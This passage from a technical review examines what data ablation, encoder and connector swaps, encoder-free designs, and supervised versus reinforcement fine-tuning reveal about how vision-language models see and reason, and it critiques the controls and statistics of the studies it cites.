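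Since a picture can add 196 tokens to the input, the image-trained model might have improved only because it practised on longer sequences. As a control, the researchers continued training the text model with 100 meaningless tokens between pairs and prevented it from attending to those tokens. Its accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5%, and its strategy remained mostly positional.

This control leaves a difference of 12 points in favour of images, but the paper's account of the training shows that the budgets did not match. The image stage began from the model that had already practised with meaningless tokens, so 57.5% is a fairer starting point than 37.2%. The standard errors of the two averages are 6.8 and 3.3 points, so a 12-point difference is suggestive at best. Before it saw any images, the model also trained on an extra text task that directly tested which shape went with a colour,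 and this could itself encourage the symbolic strategy. A convincing control would go through all the same stages with text in place of images.

Buzeta and colleagues believe that images discourage the positional strategy because an object's place in the picture is unrelated to the answer. A simpler possibility is that a visual token on a red circle can carry both the colour and the shape, whereas the text version puts them in separate tokens that the model has to connect. Pictures that showed the colour in one place and the outline in another would help distinguish the two explanations.

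### Readable before selectable

Researchers can also save copies of one model during training and see which abilities appear first. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma language model and trained only the connector, on captions. They examined the saved copies with a lens that estimates how an internal vector will affect the model's later output:

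$$\mathrm{score}_\ell(w \mid h) = u_w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ records how small changes at layer $\ell$ alter the final layer, averaged over many inputs. Norm is the language model's final rescaling step, and $u_w$ is the output matrix's vector for the word $w$. Removing $J_\ell$ gives LogitLens. A concept counts as readable when its word ranks near the top of the vocabulary.

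Huang and Wang distinguish readability from selective access, in which the concept a question asks about becomes more readable than the others in the same picture. To measure selective access in finished models, they chose 100 photographs, picked three objects in each and wrote a question about each one without naming it. A layer passes on a photograph only if the object asked about ranks above the other two for all three questions. A vector that did not depend on the question would always fail, because the same object would rank first each time.

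In Qwen3-VL-8B, the pass rate stayed near zero in the early layers of the language model and rose sharply in the later ones. It rose much less when a grey image replaced the photograph, so hints in the questions explain only a small part of the effect.

In the model Huang and Wang trained, concepts became readable early in training and reliable selection came later. Krojer and colleagues also found early readability with LatentLens, after a few thousand examples. Since the language model was frozen, it could probably already pick out what a question asked for, and the connector gradually supplied visual tokens on which that ability worked. If so, training on captions can produce selection even though captions don't answer specific questions.

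The strictness of the test could explain some of the delay. If the requested object comes first 60% of the time and the three questions are independent, the model would pass all three only 22% of the time. At 90% per question, it would pass all three 73% of the time. Steady progress on single questions would therefore look like a late jump. The comparison also can't show which captions helped, because every saved copy had trained on the same kind of data and differed only in how much.

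### Gains that need no image

Han and colleagues show that data can easily raise visual scores without improving a model's vision. Before the usual visual training, they trained their two larger models on the same kind of instructions with the images withheld. The balanced model's average rose by 0.92 points, about 70% of the gain from changing the mixture of a trillion tokens of text. Its knowledge score rose from 29.02 to 31.25, but its score on reading text and charts fell from 23.63 to 22.60. Some of the improvement may come from learning the format of the questions, but they also attribute it to shortcuts that use the language model's own knowledge. They advise against making the method standard practice because it encourages models to describe images that aren't there.

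The blind baseline can miss shortcuts that a model has yet to learn. Brown and colleagues therefore train a text-only model on the benchmark itself. They divide the questions into five parts, fine-tune Qwen2-7B on the wording and answers of four, test it on the fifth and repeat until they have tested every part. The difference from the same model's score before fine-tuning shows how much it can gain from patterns in the questions and answers:

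| Benchmark | Blind score before | Blind score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains use questions built from templates. In VSI-Bench, which has questions about space and objects in videos of rooms, "2" is the right answer to over half the counting questions. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. The size of the CV-Bench gain is less certain, since it varied between about 13 and 18 points when the researchers repeated the test. For VSI-Bench, keeping all questions about a scene in the same part of the data lowered the gain only to 17.0 points, so memorised scenes explain little of the gain.

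MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, has a different weakness. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on its questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute that score mostly to knowledge from pre-training. Changing the language model's training text could therefore raise MMMU scores without affecting vision. Han and colleagues include MMMU in their knowledge group of benchmarks.

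The most direct warning for data ablation comes from a model that did receive the videos. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions, which they had made with VSI-Bench's templates from different scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1, which looks like a large improvement in spatial understanding. But its score without the videos rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. If $V$ is the score with the videos, $B$ the score without them, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after training, the part of the gain that depends on the videos is

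$$(V_1 - B_1) - (V_0 - B_0) = (57.1 - 44.7) - (36.7 - 25.9) = 1.6$$

This calculation may understate what the model learned to see, because it doesn't count questions that the model learned to answer from either the video or the wording alone. Even so, the 20.4-point rise by itself is very poor evidence of better vision.

Brown and colleagues then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict from statistics. On the rest, the fine-tuned model scored 48.7 with the videos and 32.0 without them, a gap of 16.7 points. Removing as many questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. The filtered benchmark depends more on the videos, but fine-tuning still raised the score without them by 11.7 points, about two-thirds of the 17.4-point gain with them.

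### Familiar pictures with different answers

A model can also need the image only to recognise a famous picture and remember the answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal discs look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. A model that has read about the illusion can say that the discs are equal without comparing them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested this by editing 27 classic illusions so that the remembered answer became wrong. In an edited size illusion, for example, the two targets actually differ in size. The researchers also made control versions of the original and edited pictures without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. For each picture, they asked the model whether the targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different. The model had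 to answer both questions correctly, which random guessing would do a quarter of the time.

GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored as follows:

| Pictures | Original | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the illusion | 91.72% | 4.45% | 87.27 |
| Without the illusion | 96.55% | 52.24% | 44.31 |

GPT-5 averaged 48% on the illusions, with near-perfect scores on the originals and only 4.45% on the edited versions. That is far below guessing, so it was consistently giving the wrong answer. Recall isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also missed nearly half of the edits in the controls, which didn't contain the illusion. Perhaps some differences were small, or it tended to answer "same". The familiar pattern made the drop in accuracy about twice as large.

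Sun and colleagues use this ratio of the two drops to separate recall from weak vision. It was 1.97 for GPT-5 and 1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.1 did better as the edits became stronger, which suggests that visual evidence competed with recall. The ratio is less useful for weak models, because a model that does badly on the originals has little accuracy to lose. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B it was only 0.13, which the researchers interpret as a limit on visual processing. In a wider set of the same tests, however, that model gave the same answer to opposite questions 47% of the time, so it often failed regardless of the picture.

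The experiment changes the test images rather than the training data, so recall is only inferred from the model's behaviour. OpenAI doesn't publish what GPT-5 was trained on, and a general tendency to rely on familiar-looking patterns might produce similar errors. Training two versions of an open model, one with the classic illusions and their explanations and one without, then testing both on the edited pictures, would show how much the errors depend on having the originals in the training data.

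## What the vision encoder and the connector each contribute

Data ablation changes a model's training data but keeps its parts fixed. Researchers can also test how much the vision encoder or the connector matters by replacing it, retraining the model on the same data and comparing the scores. This is the most direct test, but the result often depends on the model's other parts.

### Swapping one part at a time

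Swapping the vision encoder requires retraining, because a connector learns to convert one particular encoder's vectors and doesn't work with another's. The result therefore depends on both the new encoder and what the connector and language model learn from it.

Comparing released models takes less compute but rarely isolates the effect of one component, even within a family. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which studies larger models that do worse than smaller ones, lists the encoder in each model. The 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL have an encoder with 300 million parameters, and the larger versions have one with 400 million. In InternVL3.5, the encoder grows from 300 million to 6 billion parameters. In 104 of the study's 375 cases, the models' encoders also differ in size.

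Even a clean swap can mislead. Suppose a team has two encoders, A and B, and two connectors, 1 and 2, and that training all four combinations would give these invented scores:

| | Connector 1 | Connector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 60 | 62 |
| Encoder B | 58 | 70 |

If the team starts with A and connector 1 and tries only a new encoder, the score falls by two points and B looks worse. With connector 2, B is eight points better. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

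$$(S_{B2} - S_{A2}) - (S_{B1} - S_{A1}) = 8 - (-2) = 10$$

When the interaction is zero, swapping a part changes the score by the same amount in any combination, so one swap is enough to measure its contribution. Here the interaction is not zero, and there is no single correct way to divide the ten points gained by moving from A1 to B2. The encoder seems to contribute −2 points and the connector 12 if the team changes the encoder first, but the encoder seems to contribute 8 and the connector 2 if the team changes the connector first.

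Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, report a real case of this, between the encoder and the language model's attention. They trained models with the same language model, Vicuna-7B, and different encoders. In half of the models, visual tokens could attend only to earlier ones, as usual. In the other half, they could attend to one another in both directions. The researchers then trained linear probes to say which of 150 kinds of thing each patch shows, such as wall, floor or sky. The score for each kind is the area that the probe labels correctly, divided by the area that either the probe or the true labels assign to it. The average over all kinds, in percent, at each model's best layer was:

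| Attention among visual tokens | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 40.74 | 35.39 |
| Both directions | 41.16 | 41.26 |

With the usual attention, CLIP leads SigLIP by more than five points, but with two-way attention the lead disappears. SigLIP also received larger images (384 pixels wide instead of 336), so neither row compares the encoders alone. But each encoder's image size was the same in both rows, so image size can't explain why the gap closed. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and training again with other random seeds might give a smaller interaction between encoder and attention type.

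### What CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 learn to keep

CLIP learns from images and their captions. In a batch of $n$ pairs, it computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between the summary vector of image $i$ and that of caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. A matching term does the same for each caption. SigLIP instead treats every combination of image and caption as a separate yes/no question about whether the two belong together.

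Both methods are forms of contrastive training, which rewards the encoder for detecting whatever distinguishes one caption from the others in the batch. If only one caption mentions a dog, the encoder can match it to its image by recognising a dog, and gains nothing by registering how many dogs there are or where they stand.

DINOv2 is trained without captions. It learns to give a small crop a vector similar to that of the larger view it came from, and to predict the vectors of patches hidden during training. This training encourages the model to encode information about every part of the picture, but does not link that information to words.

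The models that Wu, Kim and Akata trained with one-directional attention show the consequences. Their encoders stayed frozen, and all of them went through the same training on 558,000 captions and 665,000 instruction examples:

| Test | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling patches (probe on the encoder) | 34.4 | 38.7 | 45.6 |
| GQA (questions about photographs) | 62.6 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
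| POPE (is an object present?) | 86.8 | 84.4 | 87.2 |
| MMBench (general questions) | 66.4 | 63.7 | 57.7 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 46.9 | 50.2 | 14.0 |

DINOv2 is far ahead at labelling image patches, about level on GQA and POPE, and almost useless for reading text. Fu and colleagues also found that its vectors gave the best readouts but not the best answers. A developer who chose an encoder by its patch labels alone would therefore get a model that reads text very poorly.

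*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) points out that CLIP and DINO encoders differ greatly in how much data they learned from, as well as in training method. This makes it hard to tell how much of CLIP's reading ability comes from training on captions. The kind of image may also matter, since an encoder that has seen little printed text has had little chance to learn letters.

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, removed this difference by training four encoders on the same images with the same amount of computation. One used contrastive training, one used images alone, and two learned by writing captions. They then trained each encoder further, together with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. On average over 16 visual benchmarks, all four did about as well as an encoder with no earlier training, provided that the earlier training took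 no more than 15% of the total computation. So the gaps between released encoders may come largely from their data, or may shrink once the encoder keeps learning with the language model. The average could still hide a difference in one skill, such as reading.

### Combining encoders

In 2024 several groups tried to cover one encoder's weaknesses with another's strengths. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) collected pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar despite obvious visual differences, and built the MMVP benchmark from them. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing earns 25%. The paper's remedy was to give the language model vectors from both CLIP and DINOv2. The connector survey *Connector-S* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two versions of this remedy, one that takes a weighted sum of the two sets of vectors and one that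 puts both sets into the input sequence.

In *BRAVE*, Kar, Tonioni and colleagues (2024) first compared eight encoders separately, using the same language model, connector and 100 million image-text pairs. The table shows the scores for five of them. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions, and the other columns are percentages.

| Encoder | Parameters | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 | GQA | MMVP |
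|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 0.3B | 133.0 | 74.4 | 48.7 | 15.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.3B | 127.6 | 71.3 | 48.0 | 22.0 |
| SigLIP-G | 1.8B | 133.0 | 74.7 | 48.6 | 24.0 |
| EVA-CLIP-g | 1B | 140.9 | 77.0 | 50.1 | 27.3 |
| ViT-e | 3.8B | 137.8 | 75.6 | 49.1 | 25.3 |

No encoder scored highest on every test, and on GQA all eight scored between 48.0% and 50.1%. Kar and colleagues infer that encoders with quite different training can perform surprisingly alike. The connector may partly explain this, because it reduced every encoder's output to 32 vectors of 768 numbers. For CLIP, this cut the output from 263,168 numbers to 24,576. If an encoder preserves a fine detail but the connector drops it, swapping in that encoder will show no advantage.

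The MMVP column also needs caution. CLIP's low score follows from how Tong and colleagues chose the pairs. EVA-CLIP got 41 of the 150 pairs right (27.3%), and guessing would get 37 or 38, so even the best single encoder did not clearly beat chance.

Kar and colleagues then combined five encoders, including CLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2, and reached 42% on MMVP, or 63 pairs, which is well above chance. But the combined model passed 160 vectors to the language model instead of 32, so we can't tell from these two scores how much of the gain came from the variety of encoders and how much from the extra vectors.

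Cambrian-1, another 2024 model from Tong and colleagues, also combined several encoders. It used learned queries, each of which collects information from one small region of every encoder's output. Brown, Hoang and colleagues compared their encoders on Cambrian-1's 16 benchmarks, which are divided into four groups. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 have each gone back to a single encoder, which their developers train together with the rest of the model.

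### Seventy encoders and three language models

*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* makes the largest recent comparison, pairing 70 encoders with three small language models and training all 210 combinations in the same way. The goal is to predict how well a combination will perform before it is trained. Ordinary image classification scores, which ignore the language model, correlated only moderately with the trained models' results (rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.60).

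The study's own method, RAVEL, takes a collection of images with captions. For each of the $n$ images, it lists the $k$ most similar images according to the encoder, $P_i$, and the $k$ examples with the most similar captions according to the language model, $C_i$. The score is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i |P_i \cap C_i|$$

A high score means that the encoder and the language model group things in similar ways. RAVEL's rank correlations were 0.82, 0.90 and 0.83 for the three language models, while an earlier version of the same overlap measure reached only 0.36 to 0.47, worse than the classification scores. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the vectors so that a few dominant directions no longer determine which images count as similar, and some came from comparing patches instead of whole images. Fit with language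 seems to help prediction, but only when it is measured carefully, so the high correlations alone don't show that it is what matters in an encoder.

The same study offers weak evidence that the best encoder depends on the language model. TokBench, an existing benchmark, scores certain encoders without using a language model, by how well a separate network can rebuild an image from their output. The rank correlation between these scores and final performance was +0.36 with Qwen3, −0.31 with Qwen2.5 and −0.97 with SmolLM2, so the encoders' order by final performance must have changed from one language model to another. However, the coefficients suggest that only five encoders were compared, and with so few, small chance differences in score can change the order.

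### What a connector can discard

The simplest connector multiplies each encoder vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, $t_i = W v_i + b$. LLaVA used this design, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 did better with a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which has two such layers with a nonlinear function between them. In both, every patch keeps its own visual token. Neither connector has to lose information, because the new vector usually has more dimensions than the old one. LLaVA's connector turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, and this linear map can be reversed exactly if no column of $W$ is a linear combination of the others.

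Other connectors shorten the sequence to save computation. A query-based connector has a fixed set of learned vectors $q_j$, each of which collects a weighted mixture from the whole image:

$$t_j = \sum_i a_{ji}\, V v_i, \qquad a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot K v_i)}{\sum_m \exp(q_j \cdot K v_m)}$$

The matrix $K$ determines which patches a query matches, and $V$ determines what information the query gets from them. The Q-Former, introduced with BLIP-2, works this way. The queries in such a connector have to extract the information needed for any question a user might ask, unless the connector also receives the question, as the one in *BRAVE* does.

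| Connector | What it does | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or MLP | Converts each patch vector separately | Little, if the new vectors are at least as long |
| Average pooling | Averages neighbouring patches | Differences between neighbours |
| Patch merging | Joins neighbouring vectors and projects them to one | Whatever the projection leaves out |
| Convolutional | Applies learned local filters, then pools | Fine detail within each neighbourhood |
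| Query-based | Collects mixtures from the whole image into a fixed number of tokens | Anything that no query matches, and exact positions |

The type of connector and the number of tokens it produces are separate choices. Average pooling and a query-based connector can each produce 64 or 144 tokens. Replacing an MLP with a Q-Former usually changes both the type and the count, so either change could cause a drop in score.

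*MM1* (2024), which tested the design choices in a vision-language model one at a time, concluded that the connector's design matters little. Its standard configuration had a convolutional connector with 144 tokens. According to Zhu and colleagues, the alternatives it tested were average pooling and attention pooling, which also compress the image. The result therefore applies to the choice among compressing designs and doesn't imply that any number of tokens is enough. For connectors that don't compress, Krojer and colleagues similarly found that a linear connector makes visual tokens as easy to name as a three-layer one does.

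### Information that fades and returns

Wu, Kim and Akata's probes seem to tell against MM1's rating, because patches become harder to label after the connector. Their connector was a two-layer MLP in every model:

| Encoder | Attention | At the encoder | After the connector | Best language-model layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | One direction | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 |
| CLIP | Both directions | 34.4 | 32.7 | 41.2 |
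| SigLIP | One direction | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| SigLIP | Both directions | 38.7 | 32.4 | 41.3 |
| DINOv2 | One direction | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| DINOv2 | Both directions | 45.6 | 40.5 | 44.8 |

The score falls at the connector in every row and rises again inside the language model. With CLIP, it ends well above the encoder's score. Wu, Kim and Akata describe the connector as a structural bottleneck that gives up spatial detail to fit the language model. But the language model receives the image only through the connector, so its later layers couldn't have restored information that the connector had destroyed. The recovery suggests that much of the information probably survived in a form that is harder to decode with a linear probe.

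But the recovery doesn't prove that every detail survived, because a language model can also use context to improve the labels. In a room with walls and a floor, a pale area at the top is more likely to be ceiling than sky, even if the patch alone doesn't show which it is.

The researchers used attention knockout to test how this correction works. They chose images in which the probe mislabelled some patches, such as ceiling patches labelled "sky", and blocked all visual tokens from attending to those labelled "sky". More of the errors disappeared in later layers. When they blocked attention to the correctly labelled "ceiling" patches instead, more of the errors remained. They conclude that correctly labelled patches help to correct their neighbours. The results also fit a simpler rule, in which each patch shifts others towards its own label, right or wrong. Context would then improve the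 labels where most patches start out right and worsen them where most start out wrong.

This also explains why two-way attention helps. With one-directional attention, the patch in the top left corner can't attend to any other part of the image. In the CLIP model, two-way attention raised the accuracy of that patch's label from 62.0% to 76.3%. The advantage faded for later patches, which could already attend to neighbouring patches.

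None of this contradicts MM1. The experiment used only one type of connector, so it can't show that another type would do better, and a temporary fall in readability doesn't necessarily make the model answer fewer questions correctly. SigLIP had the highest TextVQA score of the three encoders, even though its readability fell the most at the connector.

### Two measures of connector loss

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured what happens at the connector without using labels. Their first measure resembles RAVEL's. For each image, they listed its nearest neighbours among other images before the connector and again after it, and calculated the share that stayed the same. They also tested whether the five nearest neighbours of a bird photograph included another bird of the same species:

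| Model | Visual tokens before and after | Neighbours kept | Species found, before | Species found, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 → 576 | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 576 → 64 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 → 144 | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

The connector changes which image vectors are nearest neighbours, far more in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA and Idefics2. Yet it makes species much easier to find in Qwen2.5-VL and harder to find in the other two. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder together with the connector, so the vectors become most meaningful only after passing through the connector.

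Qwen's result shows that a change in neighbours doesn't necessarily mean a loss of information. Take three images at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the first is the second. If a connector multiplies every first coordinate by ten, the second image moves to (10, 0) and the third becomes the nearest. Dividing every first coordinate by ten restores the original points.

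The other measure comes closer to testing for loss. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. On the COCO photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Models with higher error had lower caption scores, which looks like evidence that lossy connectors make captions worse.

Three models are too few to establish that, and their reconstruction networks differed. LLaVA's was a small MLP, while the other two models needed large transformers to restore the missing tokens. When the researchers tried a transformer on LLaVA, its error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237, although the connector was the same. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish information lost in the connector from a failure of the reconstruction network to learn. Prompt wording may also have contributed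 to Qwen2.5-VL's low caption scores, since the researchers found that model especially sensitive to it.

Comparisons within one model are more informative. For LLaVA, images with higher reconstruction error had slightly worse captions, but the rank correlation on COCO was only −0.08, and complicated images could be harder both to reconstruct and to describe. A test on photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people gives stronger evidence, because the dataset marks the region that contains the answer to each question. LLaVA's accuracy was lower when reconstruction error in that region was high, but slightly higher when error elsewhere in the image was high. This is what one would expect if the connector sometimes lost the detail needed to answer the question. For Qwen2.5-VL, Li and colleagues found no clear relationship.

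Connectors probably cause some errors on fine details, at least in LLaVA and Idefics2. This doesn't contradict MM1's rating, which is about the choice between connector designs, because two connectors can lose different details and still reach the same average score. To refute the rating, researchers would have to compare designs with the same number of tokens and find a substantial difference in answers.

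### Training the encoder from scratch, or leaving it out

Some recent models don't use a pretrained encoder. The encoder in Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was trained from scratch along with the language model. Other models, such as Fuyu-8B from 2023 and Google's Gemma 4, have no separate encoder and convert small squares of pixels almost directly into visual tokens. But Thinking Machines, which released its model Inkling as "encoder-free", gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, an encoder with 292 million parameters.

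When the encoder is removed, the model loses what the encoder learned beforehand, the parameters that only images use, and a stage of processing before the model combines images and text. Brown, Hoang and colleagues separated these effects by training every part from scratch on the same data sources. They held constant what they call lifetime compute, the total computation of all training stages except a final round of instruction tuning, so the compute used to pretrain an encoder counted toward the total.

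With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, they added 400 million more in different places. The scores are averages over the visual benchmarks and over those that require reading text or charts:

| Where the extra parameters go | Which tokens use them | All benchmarks | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder | Visual | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Nowhere (no encoder) | – | 39.0 | 25.2 |
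| Wider language model | All | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| First eight layers | Visual | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| First eight layers, as a separate branch | All | 42.3 | 30.8 |
| Last eight layers | Visual | 35.1 | 23.3 |

Removing the encoder lowered performance by more than five points, and widening the language model didn't recover them. Adding the same number of parameters to the language model's first layers, and using them only for visual tokens, worked as well as an encoder. The encoder's advantage therefore seems to come from giving images their own early processing, which doesn't have to happen in a separate network. Across language models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, the version without an encoder needed about three times as much computation to match the version with one.

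The researchers also replaced the simple conversion of pixels with a four-layer network like the one in Inkling. With images 224 pixels wide, this version scored 35.9, the lowest of any encoder-free version. With images 640 pixels wide, compressed into the same number of tokens, it matched the version with an encoder. How much leaving out the encoder hurts performance therefore depends on the size of the images and on how the model converts their pixels.

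The effect of pretraining the encoder depended on whether the language model was pretrained too. When the language model started from scratch, a contrastively pretrained encoder only matched an untrained one, even when the compute used to pretrain it wasn't counted. The pretrained encoder did worse than the untrained one when the language model had already been trained on a trillion tokens of text, mainly on reading, charts and vision-centric questions. Brown, Hoang and colleagues suggest that an untrained encoder can adapt to the language model from the start, while a pretrained one has to lose some of what it learned earlier. They pretrained their encoders only on the images used in the later training, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from released encoders such as SigLIP 2, which was trained on 40 billion image-text examples.

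In a model without a vision encoder, the connector is reduced to the step that converts the pixels, and visual processing moves into layers that also handle text. Judging by how much the visual tokens change from layer to layer, most of this processing happens in layers 4 to 13 of the encoder-free model. Researchers can still probe or retrain those layers, but they have no encoder to swap and can no longer treat vision as a separate part. When Brown, Hoang and colleagues widened the language model, its average on text benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 51.3, while its visual average fell from 39.0 to 38.6.

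## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each change

Vision-language models usually score higher on visual reasoning benchmarks, such as geometry problems with diagrams, after reinforcement learning, but the higher score doesn't show what improved. The model may read the diagram more accurately, reason better, or make better use of what it reads when it reasons. A developer needs to know which, because training that improves only the reasoning won't help with a question about a small detail in a photograph.

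Supervised fine-tuning uses supplied answers, while reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's own. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model answers each question several times. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. A failed attempt gets the same reward whether the model misread the picture or made an arithmetic error, so the training signal doesn't distinguish these errors.

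### Three scores in place of one

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared three published training recipes: OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1. Each applies supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, and the developers released the model from each stage. The researchers replaced the single benchmark score with three:

$$M_{\text{vision}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{I}\big[f(i_n, p_n) = y_n \text{ and } f(b_n, p_n) \neq y_n\big]$$

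$$M_{\text{alignment}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{I}\big[f(i_n, p_n) = y_n \text{ and } f(b_n, d_n, p_n) = y_n\big]$$

$$M_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{I}\big[f(p_n) = y_n\big]$$

Here $f$ gives the model's answer, $p$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer, $i$ the image, $b$ a black image of the same size and $d$ a written description of the original image. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The vision score counts general questions that the model gets right only when it has the image. The alignment score counts mathematical questions that it gets right both from the image and from the description. The reasoning score is accuracy on mathematics problems given as text.

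| Recipe | Stage | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Before both stages | 38 | 46 | 63 |
| OpenMMReasoner | Supervised | 47 | 55 | 78 |
| | Reinforcement | 42 | 61 | 78 |
| MMR1 | Supervised | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| | Reinforcement | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | Supervised | 40 | 56 | 81 |
| | Reinforcement | 35 | 59 | 88 |

Average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at both stages in every recipe. But the vision score fell by five points during reinforcement learning in two recipes and rose by six in the third. Alignment was the only ability that improved every time, by three to eight points, although Li and colleagues list it among the abilities that don't improve steadily.

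A change in one ability can alter the score for another. If a model learns to guess an answer without the picture, that question no longer counts towards its vision score, even if the model sees as well as before. Better mathematics alone can also raise the alignment score. Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems from the image and 70% from the description, and success on one is independent of success on the other. It will solve 49% both ways. If better mathematics raises both figures to 80%, the alignment score rises to 64%, although the link between vision and reasoning hasn't changed.

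The differences are also small given how few questions each test seems to have. All the scores are whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 questions per test, and a score near 50% would then have a standard error of five points. A change in the same direction across all three recipes is therefore better evidence than the size of any one change.

### Which layers do what, and which ones change

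To relate the scores to parts of the model, Li and colleagues first looked for the layers that handle vision and reasoning in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it was before either stage of training. For vision, they used causal patching on pairs of images that differed only in the printed word, the number of objects, an object's location, or whether an object was present. They swapped the visual tokens at one layer and recorded how often the answer changed. For reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time and measured the rise in errors on text-only mathematics.

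Recognising an object depended mainly on visual tokens in the early layers, while reading, counting and locating depended on them into the middle layers. Skipping a layer hurt mathematics most in the late layers. The researchers then divided the language model's 28 layers into early (the first ten), middle (the next nine) and late (the last nine). They describe this division as a rough guide rather than a set of real boundaries.

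Next they measured how far each stage of training had moved the weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the change and its size are

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{trained}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the size of the change along separate directions. The change is spread over three directions if the values are 10, 9 and 8, but lies almost entirely in one if they are 10, 1 and 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made their largest changes in the middle layers. In the middle and late layers, the singular values fell more steeply for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, so its changes were concentrated in fewer directions.

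As written, the formula subtracts the weights of the base model. If the researchers applied it that way to the final checkpoint, the result also includes the changes from supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting the supervised checkpoint instead would better isolate the changes from reinforcement learning. They also found that after reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning tokens attended more to the visual tokens in the later layers, in all three recipes.

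### Transplanting layers

A large change in a layer's weights needn't matter to the answers. To test which changes do, Li and colleagues built hybrid models from the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning. They copied whole groups of layers from one to the other without any further training. This works because both checkpoints come from the same model, so their layers still fit together. The table gives the change in score relative to the supervised checkpoint, with the recipes in the order OpenMMReasoner, MMR1, ReVisual-R1:

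| Layers taken from the later checkpoint | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −2, +1, −3 | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle | −3, −3, 0 | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late | +1, −3, +2 | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |
| Early and middle | −2, +1, +1 | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early and late | −7, −1, +6 | 0, +11, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| Middle and late | −5, −7, +2 | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
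| All | −5, +6, −5 | +6, +8, +3 | 0, +2, +7 |

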